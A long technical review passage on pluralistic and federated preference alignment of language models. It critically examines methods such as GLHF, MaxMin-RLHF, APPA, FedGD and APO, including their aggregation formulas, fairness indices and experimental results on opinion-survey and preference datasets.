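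Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also give different people different answers, but use groups defined in advance. Their method, GLHF, has a mix of answers for each group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a blend of those mixes. With enough data, it meets the distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

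They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving all four coffees equally often, without training, gave 1.12. Training on the whole population raised average benefit but left the worst-served group worse off than no training.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue as 16 different personas. The distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. The results show how much a system can gain by adapting to groups, but the system must know each user's groups during and after training.

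### Can one group's scores be compared with another's?

MaxMin-RLHF assumes that a score of 0.2 for one group is worse than a score of 0.6 for another. Choices between answers can't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores within a group. Suppose group 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1, while group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to group 2's scores would predict the same choices, but the minimum would be 2 for A and 1 for B, so A would win.

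Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine this constant for any group. They restrict the form of the reward function enough to make comparisons well defined, but this restriction is a mathematical convention and doesn't measure which group is worse off.

The average avoids this problem because the extra 3 points raise both answers equally. But it still depends on the units of each group's scores, which in a Bradley-Terry model reflect how consistently people choose. Someone who always picks the shorter of two answers gets a large difference in scores even if length barely matters to them. Gölz and colleagues avoid the dependence on units by assuming that everyone has the same b and a utility between 0 and 1, which may not hold for real users.

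The α family depends on units too. Multiplying every score by 5 has the same effect as changing α from −1 to −5, which switches the winner in the earlier example from X to Y. Multiplying the groups' scores together avoids this dependence on units, as Park and colleagues note of a rival family of rules, but the result then depends on where the scale's zero lies. In the example, the products are 0.162 for X and 0.216 for Y, so Y wins. If every score were 1 point higher, the products would be 4.33 and 4.10, and X would win.

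*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes constraints that require fewer comparisons between people. A developer can maximize average benefit on condition that nobody ends up worse off than under a random model, or that nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained. Both constraints compare each person's result with that person's own alternatives. Choosing among the models that meet the constraint still requires adding up different people's scores, but the constraint limits how much an error in scaling those scores can harm any one group.

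Users can also misreport their scores to influence training. Under the maxmin rule, which prioritizes the group with the lowest score, a group gains control of training by appearing to be badly served. Park and colleagues propose charging for each report, with the charge set so that reporting honestly is each person's best strategy. That might work with a paid panel, but it is hard to see how a developer would charge users for rating responses with a thumbs button.

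### People, groups or countries

Even with perfectly comparable scores, the result depends on how people are divided into groups and whether the average is taken over groups or people. In the example with X and Y, the average favours X because two of the three groups like it. If the developer recorded the third group as two groups with the same scores, the average for X would fall from 0.667 to 0.55 and Y would win. Merging the first two groups would have the same effect. Averaging over people instead of groups would give X a score of 0.83 if the third group were 10% of the population and 0.48 if it were 60%.

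Duplicating a group doesn't change the minimum, but splitting a group whose members disagree can change it. Suppose the first group's score of 0.6 for Y averages two-thirds of its members at 0.85 and one-third at 0.1. If that third became its own group, the minimum for Y would be 0.1, below the 0.2 for X, and X would win. The finest possible split would make each person a group, but few people supply enough comparisons to train a reward model.

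The same issue arises between countries. Weighting countries equally gives a person in a small country far more influence than a person in a large one, while weighting people equally lets a few large countries decide most contested pairs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats population weights, equal weights and max-min rules as reflecting different moral priorities, so better predictions can't show which rule is right.

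The developer usually defines the groups as well. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers typically sort people by demographics or by patterns in their preferences. Demographic groups are easy to explain, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Groups based on preferences fit the data better, but their members may not know that they belong together and can't easily object to how the system represents them. The developer also chooses how many groups to look for, and Chakraborty and colleagues looked for two because they had simulated two.

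### When a minority view shouldn't prevail

A rule that protects the worst-served group does so even when that group wants something harmful. If 1% of users want help harassing people, a model that refuses will serve them badly, and MaxMin-RLHF will train it to satisfy them once the algorithm identifies them as a group. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

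Halpern and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by removing reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. Suppose their set of functions has a typical error of 1 percentage point, and the least divisive function possible disagrees with a random person on 5% of comparisons. With one setting of their theorem, a function counts as an outlier if it disagrees on more than 67% of comparisons. Such functions hold at most 10% of the weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most 11 percentage points. A group that differs from others only on a few contested pairs would not have its function removed. But the test measures how unpopular a view is rather than how harmful, so it treats an unusual religious view the same as a demand for dangerous advice, and it would keep a harmful view that many people share.

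Some disagreements also have a right answer. Two of the six explanations in the blue-sky test were false, and a system that expressed each view in proportion to how many people held it would repeat common mistakes. A developer therefore needs limits that don't come from the preference data.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that developers report what they have restricted, who set the restriction and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It adds that these choices may need public participation or institutional backing in high-stakes settings.

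## APPA: giving more weight to groups the model serves badly

APPA (adaptive preference pluralistic alignment) is a milder rule than MaxMin-RLHF. Each group keeps its data, scores the model's answers and sends only the scores to a server, which gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low. Mahmoud Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Salma Elmalaki of the University of California, Irvine, built it in three stages: a predictor of each group's opinions in March 2025, a comparison of rules for combining scores in December 2025, and APPA in April 2026. In their experiments, all the groups are simulated clients and the language models are small, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

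### Predicting what a group thinks

The experiments use opinion surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, most of them from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, it records the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of people in Russia chose the economy. A second dataset, OpinionQA, does the same for demographic groups in the United States.

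Many countries answered only some of the questions, so a system that needs every country's answer to every question has to estimate the missing answers. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a small model to make such estimates. Given a few questions and one country's answers to them, the model predicts how that country would answer another question. The countries train it together using FedAvg, which weights each country by the size of its dataset.

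The federated predictor matched the preferences of countries it had not trained on about 4% better than a centralized version did, and was about equally fair to them. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds of exchange with the server instead of 1,180 passes through the data. But each country made six local passes per round, or about 3,800 in total, so the federated version probably needed more computation.

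### From many scores to one reward

Before *APPA* applies its rule, the server fine-tunes the language model on one label per question, the most common answer across all groups. This pulls the model towards majority views. The rest of the training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. One iteration has five steps:

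1. The model answers a batch of survey questions. In the distribution task, it estimates the share of people who would choose each option. In the ranking task, it lists the options from most to least popular.
2. The server sends these answers to every group.
3. Each group uses the predictor, which no longer changes, to estimate its own members' views. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer matches them.
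4. The server combines the groups' scores for each answer into one reward.
5. PPO makes answers with high rewards more likely, and the server updates its record of how well each group has done.

That record is a running average. If s_g is group g's average score in the current batch, its history h_g becomes

new h_g = 0.8 · old h_g + 0.2 · s_g

The server turns the histories into weights with a reversed softmax, a formula that gives the largest weight to the lowest history:

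a_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ exp((1 − h_k)/T), with T = 0.1

The sum runs over all groups, so the weights add up to one. For an answer that N groups have scored r₁ to r_N, the combined reward is

R = log[(exp(a₁r₁) + … + exp(a_N r_N)) / N]

This adapts Park and colleagues' α family, replacing their single fixed setting with a separate weight for each group. The server uses the formula only when the groups' scores differ enough. To decide, it calculates a fairness index, which is the average over all questions in the batch of

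1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

where μ is the mean of the groups' scores on a question and σ is their standard deviation. An index of 1 means that every group gave the same score. At 0.99 or above, the server takes a plain average instead.

Suppose group 1 has a history of 0.8 and group 2 a history of 0.6. Their weights are then 0.12 and 0.88. If the histories were 0.80 and 0.78, the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows how the weighting changes the choice between two answers.

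| Answer | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Plain average | Reward, histories 0.8 and 0.6 | Reward, histories 0.80 and 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.288 | 0.342 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.331 | 0.323 |

The plain average favours X. APPA favours Y when there is a large gap between the groups' histories, because Y is better for the group that has done badly. When the gap is small, APPA also favours X.

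The formula gives a group extra weight only if the model has served it badly in the past. If two groups have equal histories, unequal scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.290, slightly more than the 0.275 from two scores of 0.55. With dozens of groups, each weight is usually so small that this effect disappears and the formula is almost a weighted average.

Under the pure minimum, training can stall when the lowest group's score never changes. APPA avoids this because every group keeps some weight, so differences in the other groups' scores still affect the reward. These differences are small, but PPO rescales the rewards in each batch before using them, so they can guide training.

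### Why the threshold moved from 0.9 to 0.99

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) introduced the adaptive rule and compared it with the average, minimum and maximum on GlobalOpinionQA. In that version, the rule switched to a plain average once the fairness index reached 0.9. This threshold is much looser than it sounds, because with two groups the index falls below 0.9 only if one group's score is less than half of the other's. The index averages 0.96 for answers X and Y in the table.

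Before any PPO, the fine-tuned model in that comparison already had an index of 0.98 on one measure of distance between distributions and 0.97 on another. With these measures as rewards, the adaptive weights would rarely have been active. Consistent with this, the adaptive rule and the plain average gave nearly identical results.

On the ranking task, the fine-tuned model's index was between 0.83 and 0.89, so the adaptive weights could make a difference. With the Borda score as the reward, the adaptive rule reached an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the plain average. But the worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under the plain average. (Srewa and colleagues give 0.61 as the worst-group score in their text, but their table lists it as the average.) Even the maximum rule, which rewards an answer by the score of the country that likes it most, matched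 the adaptive rule's 0.45 for the worst-served country.

*APPA* raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active for most of training. On the main task, predicting distributions on GlobalOpinionQA, its untrained models already had an index of about 0.94, so at the old threshold the server would have used plain averaging from the first iteration.

### Results for the worst-served group

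The researchers tested Gemma (2 billion parameters), Llama (3 billion) and Qwen (0.6 billion). The minimum rule in these tests uses the lowest group score for each answer, which may come from a different group each time. MaxMin-RLHF instead looks for the group with the lowest average score. The table gives the worst-served group's score on held-out questions. The "before PPO" scores were measured after fine-tuning.

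| Survey and task | Model | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, distributions | Gemma | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
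| OpinionQA, distributions | Gemma | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| | Llama | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, APPA did best for the worst-served country with all three models on both tasks. The researchers' headline figure, an improvement of up to 28% over the average rule, comes from Gemma on the ranking task, where the worst-served country scored 0.359 under the average rule and 0.461 under APPA. On the distribution task, the same model's score rose from 0.812 to 0.843, or 4%.

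The 28% improvement is also partly due to a low starting point. Gemma's worst ranking score was 0.434 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the most common answers cut it to 0.329, and the average rule recovered less than a third of the loss. APPA's score was only 6% higher than the score before fine-tuning.

The ranking score gives credit only for options in exactly the right position, with more credit near the top. With four options, swapping the top two cuts the score from 1 to 0.3, and a random order would average 0.25. A worst-group score of 0.230 or 0.315 on OpinionQA is therefore not much better than guessing, if it's better at all.

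Most of the exceptions also come from OpinionQA. On the ranking task, the minimum rule did better than APPA for the worst-served group with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, that group ended up slightly worse off under APPA than before PPO. On the distribution task with Qwen, the minimum rule's average score was 0.823 and APPA's was 0.780. The researchers suggest that Qwen is so small that it responds too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to steer it. That may be right, but APPA helped the same model on GlobalOpinionQA.

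They also plotted separate scores for eight countries, and none of them did worse under APPA than with the untrained model. With Gemma, all eight scored 0.88 or 0.89, above the average of 0.861 for all countries, so they can't include the worst-served country, which scored 0.843.

### Do the weights explain the gains?

APPA seems not to have made the other groups worse off, although rules that protect the worst-served group usually do. On GlobalOpinionQA, it had a higher average score than the average rule in all six comparisons, even though the average rule trains directly for a high average. With Qwen on the distribution task, the average rule finished at 0.726, slightly below its starting point of 0.730, while APPA reached 0.824. The average rule's training seems to have gone badly in that run. The published tables have no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of APPA's lead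 would remain if the experiments were repeated.

The sizes of the weights raise a similar doubt. On the distribution task for GlobalOpinionQA, the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.786 on average and 0.779 for its worst-served country. A gap of 0.007 in the histories would give that country only 7% more weight than an average one. Under the average rule, the gap had grown to 0.027 by the end of training, which would still add only about 31%. In OpinionQA, the gap before PPO was 0.121, enough to give the worst-served group more than three times the weight of an average one. Yet APPA's advantage over the average rule was 0.031 on GlobalOpinionQA and 0.019 on OpinionQA, so the adaptive weights appear to have helped more on the dataset where they would have been closer to equal.

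Test scores only roughly reflect the histories, and gaps can open during training. On the ranking task, the average rule left Gemma's worst-served country 0.11 below the average, a gap that would triple its weight under APPA. A run that kept the logarithmic formula but fixed all the weights at the same value would be a useful control. If that run did as well as APPA, the histories would not be responsible for the gains.

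I also trust the worst-group scores more than the fairness index. With Gemma, on the distribution task for GlobalOpinionQA, the average country scored about 0.026 higher than the worst-served one under both the average and the minimum rule, but the two rules' fairness indices were far apart, at 0.9695 and 0.9995. The two indices differ by exactly 0.0300 for all three models, and the researchers don't explain why.

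The fairness index can also be close to 1 when the model makes a large error for one country. Suppose the question about democracy and the economy had only two options, and the model predicted that 58% of people would choose the economy. That prediction would be 17 points too high for the United States, 9 points too high for Turkey and 25 points too low for Russia. APPA's distribution score for GlobalOpinionQA is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The three countries' scores would be about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.94, and the fairness index would be 0.9995, which matches the level APPA reached.

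The score also penalizes a model only slightly for missing rare opinions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of a group that splits 70–20–10 between three options and a model that predicts 70–30–0. The model gives no weight to an answer that one person in ten chose, but its score under APPA would still be about 0.95.

### Each country is one client

The average rule in the APPA paper gives each country the same weight, whatever its population. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki say that simple averaging favours majority groups, but in this experiment the "majority" is the largest set of countries with similar opinions, which may not contain most of the people. APPA's own weights don't depend on population either, and a country gets more weight if its past scores are low.

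The model also gives all countries the same answer. It is prompted to say what "a typical group" would choose, without being told which group, so the best possible answer is a compromise. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, without this kind of training. DeepSeek-R1 matched survey answers from its six closest countries about equally well, although those countries differed somewhat from one another, and the study concluded that it reflected an "average" view across countries. Similar scores for every country may therefore mean only that the model's answers fall somewhere between theirs.

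In the distribution task, a country's target includes minority opinions but doesn't record who holds them. The target for the United States, for example, includes the 41% of Americans who put the economy first. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a model could swap the two groups' figures and still predict the national figure of 50% perfectly. APPA would give the country a perfect score, so the model's errors about the two groups could not raise the country's weight. The ranking task also discards the sizes of the minorities, because a 51–49 split and a 90–10 split produce the same order.

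Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages omit significant variation within countries and call them a necessary simplification. This simplification was reasonable for a dataset meant to measure whose opinions a model resembles, but the omitted variation matters more when the same averages determine what a model learns.

OpinionQA's groups are smaller, but they overlap. They include men, white people, Protestants, conservatives, Republicans and people who live in the South. A white Republican man who lives in the South belongs to at least four of these groups, whereas someone whose characteristics the survey doesn't record may belong to very few. If several overlapping groups score badly for the same reason, the server raises the weight of each, so people who belong to more than one of them benefit more than once.

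### Predicted opinions as the target

In both training and testing, APPA compares the model with the predictor's estimates instead of people's actual answers. If the predictor misjudges a country, the model learns the mistake and then scores well for repeating it. The risk is probably greatest for countries with little survey data. FedAvg gives them less influence over the predictor, so the predictor may rely on patterns from larger datasets and make these countries look more like the rest than they are. APPA would then measure smaller gaps between countries than exist and give too little weight to the unusual ones.

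Testing the final model on survey answers that neither it nor the predictor had seen would reveal such errors. The results so far show that APPA can fit one small model to a set of predicted opinions.

They also cover only predictions of survey answers. A model that correctly predicts that 41% of Americans prefer a strong economy may still write essays that only the other 59% like. *APPA* leaves longer writing to future work because it is not yet clear how a group should score an essay. Srewa and colleagues also note that their survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy, and they call for tests with more conflicting preferences.

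Treating a group as one client also changes what federated learning protects. A country's answers never reach the server, but its residents must still give them to whoever collects them, which could be a national survey institute.

### If a group stops answering

Every group took part in every round of PluralLLM's training, and APPA requires a score from every group for every answer. APPA's published algorithm has no step for a group that fails to respond. The following points are inferred from the formulas, and the researchers did not test them.

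The outcome would depend on what the server does with the missing group's history:

- If the server counts silence as a score of zero, the history falls by a fifth each round. After five missed rounds it drops from 0.8 to 0.26. If the only other group still has a history of 0.8, the absent group holds more than 99% of the weight when it returns, even if the model serves it well.
- If the server freezes the history, the weight reflects how well the model served the group when it left. Suppose it left at 0.6 and the other group is at 0.8. It comes back with 88% of the weight. If the model now serves both equally well, at 0.8, it still holds 66% after five more rounds.
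- If a group joins late with the usual starting history of zero, while 49 others have histories of 0.8, it begins with 98% of the weight.

The running average would correct these distortions within ten rounds or so if the group stayed connected. A group that repeatedly disconnected could pull the model sharply towards its own opinions each time it returned.

A group has no influence while it is away, however large its weight, because the weight multiplies a score that the group hasn't sent. ACE uses stored gradients for absent groups, but these go out of date. APPA could avoid that problem more easily because its predictor is frozen. A group could leave a few example answers with the server, which could then calculate the group's scores for any new answer. But the federated design was meant to keep those examples private.

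The server also cannot check the scores it receives. In the example with two groups, a group that reported 0.6 when its real score was 0.8 could raise its weight from 50% to 88%, and it would keep the extra weight as long as it kept reporting low scores. A worst-group rule creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

People who are missing from a group's own data are harder to detect. If a country's survey reached only people with reliable internet access, the country would still return a score in every round. Its history would look complete, and the server would have no basis in the scores for giving the missing people more weight.

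## FedGD: how the shared model affects later personalization for minorities

FedBiscuit, MaxMin-RLHF and APPA each produce one model for everyone, which can't satisfy all users when they disagree about which of two responses is better. With personal models, one person could get humorous answers and another serious ones. But few people supply enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, so federated systems usually train a shared model first and let each client adapt its own copy. Minorities can still end up with worse personal models if the shared model is harder for them to adapt. FedGD, a method by Kim and colleagues, tries to prevent this by giving every group of like-minded clients equal weight while the shared model trains.

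### A starting point that suits nobody

FedGD's main test used the same 40 simulated clients as FedBiscuit's. Each client prefers either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. Each had 1,300 comparisons, half about level and half about humour, and set aside 100 of them for validation and testing. The clients trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters for 200 rounds, with five clients per round. Each client then trained its own copy for ten more steps. The table shows average accuracy before and after those steps.

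| Starting model | Equal groups, before | Equal groups, after | Unequal groups, before | Unequal groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, one model | 50.5% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| Pooled data, one model per true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| FedAvg, one model | 50.4% | 93.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| FedAvg with balanced sampling | – | – | 55.0% | 92.4% |

With ten clients in each group, the FedAvg model started out no better than chance. After ten steps, it outperformed models trained only on each client's own group.

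Kim and colleagues explain this by separating two things a reward model has to learn: how to tell an elementary answer from a PhD-level one, and which of the two to score higher. All 40 clients need the first and disagree only about the second. As a simplified example, let d measure how well the model detects the difference and let s, between −1 and 1, represent which answer it favors, so that the elementary answer's score exceeds the other's by d × s. If half of the clients return d = 10 and s = 1, and the other half return d = 10 and s = −1, the average is d = 10 and s = 0. The averaged model detects the difference as well as any client's model but scores the two answers equally, so each client only has to adjust s to personalize it.

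The scores fit this account. On pairs that the FedAvg model got wrong, the better answer scored an average of 2.3 points below the worse one. With pooled training, the average deficit was 15.8 points. If ten steps could raise a score difference by 10 points, they would correct an average-sized FedAvg mistake but not an average-sized pooled one. In the experiment, ten steps corrected 92% of the FedAvg model's mistakes and 21% of the pooled model's.

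The loss is also flatter around the FedAvg model, which means that its gradient changes little from one step to the next. The researchers measured this with the gradient quotient, the average over all parameters of

|g(θ − ηg(θ)) / g(θ) − 1|

where g is a client's gradient and η the step size. A value near zero means that the next step continues in the same direction, so the steps add up. The quotient was 0.10 for FedAvg, 1.14 for the pooled model and 0.86 for the separate group models.

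Opposing preferences should cancel in pooled training too. The pooled model would score the two answers almost equally if it had learned only the 50–50 split, so its large score differences suggest that it memorized individual comparisons. FedAvg avoided this only under certain settings. Its advantage over pooled training grew as clients trained longer between averages, and mostly vanished when the learning rate was ten times smaller.

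### When one side is larger

In the unequal test, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 clients each and the two that preferred PhD-level answers had five each. Ten steps of adaptation did not improve FedAvg's average accuracy. Before adaptation, accuracy was 98% for the elementary-humorous group but about 10% for the PhD-serious group, and the other two groups must have averaged about 48%. The three less accurate groups improved slowly and still trailed the elementary-humorous group after 80 steps.

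In the simplified example, a 30–10 split gives an average s of 0.5 instead of 0, and further rounds can push it higher. The real model had shifted so far that, on its mistakes, it scored the better answer 27 points too low. A training step was in the right direction for 97% of these mistakes, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

The size of the majority can't fully explain these results. Clients were split 20–20 on humour, yet accuracies of 98% and 10% are possible only if the model nearly always chose the humorous answer. The elementary-serious group did far worse than the best-served group, though the two were the same size. If the model had learned the 75–25 split on level exactly, the score difference would be log 3, or about 1.1, instead of 27. Training seems to have pushed the model too far, perhaps towards the preferences of clients that had taken part recently.

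*Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by the study's lead author, includes an earlier test with a different imbalance. The elementary-serious and PhD-humorous groups had 15 clients each, and the other two groups had five each. The single FedAvg model still gave the best average results after adaptation. Clients in this test were split 20–20 on both level and humour, so unequal groups may do little harm as long as clients are evenly split on each preference.

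Longer training also helped. After 400 rounds with the original unequal groups, FedAvg reached 90.6% after ten steps of adaptation and 93.8% after 80. The claim in the study's abstract that imbalance leaves minority clients "too far from the boundary to recover" is too strong given this result, since imbalance delayed their adaptation but didn't prevent it. The delay is still a drawback, because 80 steps process 1,280 comparisons, slightly more than a client's whole training set, while ten steps process 160.

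### Finding the groups and balancing the rounds

When the server draws five of the 40 clients at random, a group of five clients has no member in 49% of rounds. Balanced client sampling draws one client from each group and a fifth client from any group. With the unequal groups, this lifted every group above 90% within ten steps.

A real server wouldn't know the groups, so FedGD spends the first half of its rounds looking for them:

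1. The server assigns clients at random to K temporary models, and each client trains the model of its own group.
2. Every 20 rounds, each client moves to the model that fits it best, as in FedBiscuit.
3. The server resets the K models to a common average, so that none keeps what it learned from former members, and training resumes.
4. Halfway through, the server fixes the groups and discards the temporary models.
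5. It trains a new reward model, drawing clients evenly from the groups. It averages the returned models within each group first and then across groups.

Unlike FedBiscuit, FedGD doesn't force the groups to be equal in size. With K set to four, it found the true groups exactly. The fresh start in step 5 helped because the common average was affected by errors in the early groupings. Continuing from that average instead lowered accuracy after adaptation from 94.6% to 88.0% with equal-sized groups and from 92.4% to 91.0% with unequal ones.

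However, the search uses up training time. When both methods had 400 rounds and the groups were unequal, FedGD led FedAvg by 1.8 points after ten adaptation steps but had no lead after 80, so it speeds up adaptation but does not improve the final model.

FedGD also gives the ten PhD clients half of the total weight, twice their share of the population. Inverse-probability weights would give them only a quarter. The extra weight is easier to defend here than in a model that everyone has to use, since the shared model is only a starting point. But it places a burden on the minority, because a client in a group of five trains about two and a half times as often as a client in a group of 15. The simulated clients were always available. If each member of a group of five were available only a fifth of the time, about a third of the rounds would have nobody available from that group.

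Setting K, the number of groups FedGD looks for, to the wrong value had little effect. With K = 2, FedGD separated the clients by level and reached 91.0% after ten steps. With K = 3, it merged the two PhD groups and reached 92.8%. The merger gave elementary clients two-thirds of the weight, so a two-to-one imbalance seems harmless, although a three-to-one imbalance did cause harm.

However, Kim and colleagues varied only the number of groups, and every grouping they found kept elementary and PhD clients apart. Two groups based on humour would each have contained 15 elementary clients and five PhD clients. Drawing evenly from those groups would have left the imbalance unchanged, and FedGD would have wasted half its rounds.

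### Smaller gains with real annotators

The 34 real annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and their preference groups are unknown. After 240 steps of adaptation, FedGD predicted 64.4% of their held-out choices, FedAvg 63.0%, pooled training 61.0% and FedBiscuit 57.1%. Models trained only on each annotator's own data reached 54.6%. FedGD's lead over FedAvg is about 24 of 1,700 test comparisons in a single run.

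The lead was similar with larger models, at 70.3% against 68.5% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 72.4% against 71.5% for a Gemma model with 2 billion. With Gemma, training only on an annotator's own data gave 67.7%, compared with 66.4% for pooled training followed by adaptation, so a stronger base model may make the shared stage less important. These figures are averages over annotators whose groups are unknown, so they don't show whether a minority gained. The annotators had made over 4,000 comparisons each on average, far more than most chatbot users would make.

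Kim and colleagues trained reward models but didn't tune a language model. A personal reward model could choose among several answers from a shared language model, but this helps only if one of the answers suits the user. Zhang and colleagues found that often none of them suits people with traditional values.

### Private adapters on a shared language model

Other designs personalize the language model itself. FedGD starts personalizing after shared training ends, whereas *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) trains the shared and personal parts together. Each client keeps a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model. The adapter has about 12,000 numbers for a matrix of 590,000. In each round, the client downloads the shared model, trains it together with the adapter using the DPO loss, and sends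 back only the change to the shared model, so the upload is as large as in plain FedDPO.

The adapter is meant to absorb what is peculiar to a client, so that the shared updates conflict less. In place of the disagreement term in Jiang's earlier bound for distributed DPO, the new bound has

16L²η²Eκ_eff² + Cε

where κ_eff² is the disagreement that remains after every adapter has absorbed all it can, ε measures how far the adapters are from that point, and C is a constant. Personalization improves the bound only if it reduces the first term by more than Cε. The proof doesn't guarantee any reduction when the clients' adapters change the model in unrelated directions. Adapters also can't absorb disagreement in layers that they don't modify.

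The second term is a particular concern for users who connect intermittently. An adapter trains only in the rounds its client joins, so a client that rarely joins will probably have a poorly trained one. By the time the client returns, the shared model also differs from the version the adapter was fitted to.

The experiments were as small as Jiang's earlier ones, with five simulated clients and a language model of the same size. The personalized method ended with a smaller gradient than plain FedDPO but comparable accuracy. Jiang and Sarkar measured its accuracy on the pairs the clients had trained on, where it averaged about 80% and ranged from 75% to 85% across clients. A small gradient was a poor guide to how well the model served people, since the most accurate of the four adapter sizes tested also had the largest gradient. When only one client joined each round, noise hid any benefit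 from personalization.

### A short code for each user's preferences

Koo and colleagues summarize each client's preferences in a list of 32 numbers. The list is a latent variable, meaning it is inferred rather than directly observed. A small network on the client estimates it by comparing the language model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers. The list then influences which of two answers a selector chooses. After the federated rounds, the server uses the selector to tune one language model that takes the list as an extra input. The model can then answer the same question cautiously for one person and in more detail for another.

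When each client has little data, the lists tend to become almost identical, which removes the personalization. The method counters this by pulling each client's estimate towards a weighted mixture of other clients' lists, with the weights learned so that similar clients count more. The server also sorts the clients into two types, and training pushes the lists of the two types apart.

Under FedGD, minorities faced roughly half the 7- or 8-point penalty they faced under FedBiscuit. In the same test, with ten simulated clients, reducing helpfulness clients from 80% of the total to 20% lowered the helpfulness win rate from 68.3% to 64.9%. The same reduction in harmlessness clients lowered the harmlessness win rate from 90.3% to 87.2%. Scarce data still hurt in the evenly split test with the same Qwen model, where spreading the data over 100 clients instead of ten lowered the helpfulness win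 rate from 66.5% to 55.2%.

The method also worked for newcomers. Koo and colleagues kept ten clients out of training, then estimated each one's list from that client's own comparisons without changing the model. The newcomers' win rates were 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, 2 to 3 points below those of clients who had taken part. A phone that missed every round could still get tailored answers if its owner had made some comparisons. But every newcomer belonged to one of the two types in the training data, so the method was not tested on people with a third kind of preference.

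The list takes up only 256 bytes per client, but it records what somebody prefers, and the server receives it and passes it on to the next round's clients. Jiang and Sarkar keep their adapters on the device partly because weights trained on a person's choices could reveal that person's preferences.

### Adapting with 20 comparisons

Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, designed a system for users who can supply very little data. Their method, APO, trains a model to rewrite another model's answers according to weights that the user sets, such as 63% for helpfulness, 25% for humour and 11% for harmlessness. The server groups users whose most neglected objectives come in the same order, then subdivides these groups by how the users' losses would need to change. Each group trains a shared starting model, using an update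 rule designed to avoid worsening the objective on which the user is currently worst served. In a second stage, clients repeatedly adapt the shared model with 20 examples, and the server moves it towards the adapted versions.

The researchers simulated 131 training clients on one dataset and 95 on another, with 50 examples each. They tested the system on new clients with new weights, who each adapted a 3-billion-parameter model with 20 examples. A reward model scored the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama, APO scored 0.83 on the first dataset and 0.79 on the second, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for clients who adapted a FedAvg model.

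These scores appear to be APO's best results rather than typical ones. In a separate analysis of the second dataset, its average score was 0.72 and its best was 0.79. Across several stopping points in training, it led FedAvg by an average of 3.3 points on the first dataset and 1.8 on the second.

The gains were also uneven. On the first dataset, they were largest for two groups that gave more weight to helpfulness, and that dataset contains much more feedback about helpfulness than about safety. Learning from others helps most when they have already supplied data on what a user cares about. The second dataset's objectives were helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which users weigh differently but rarely want opposite things from.

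### Users who can't adapt the model

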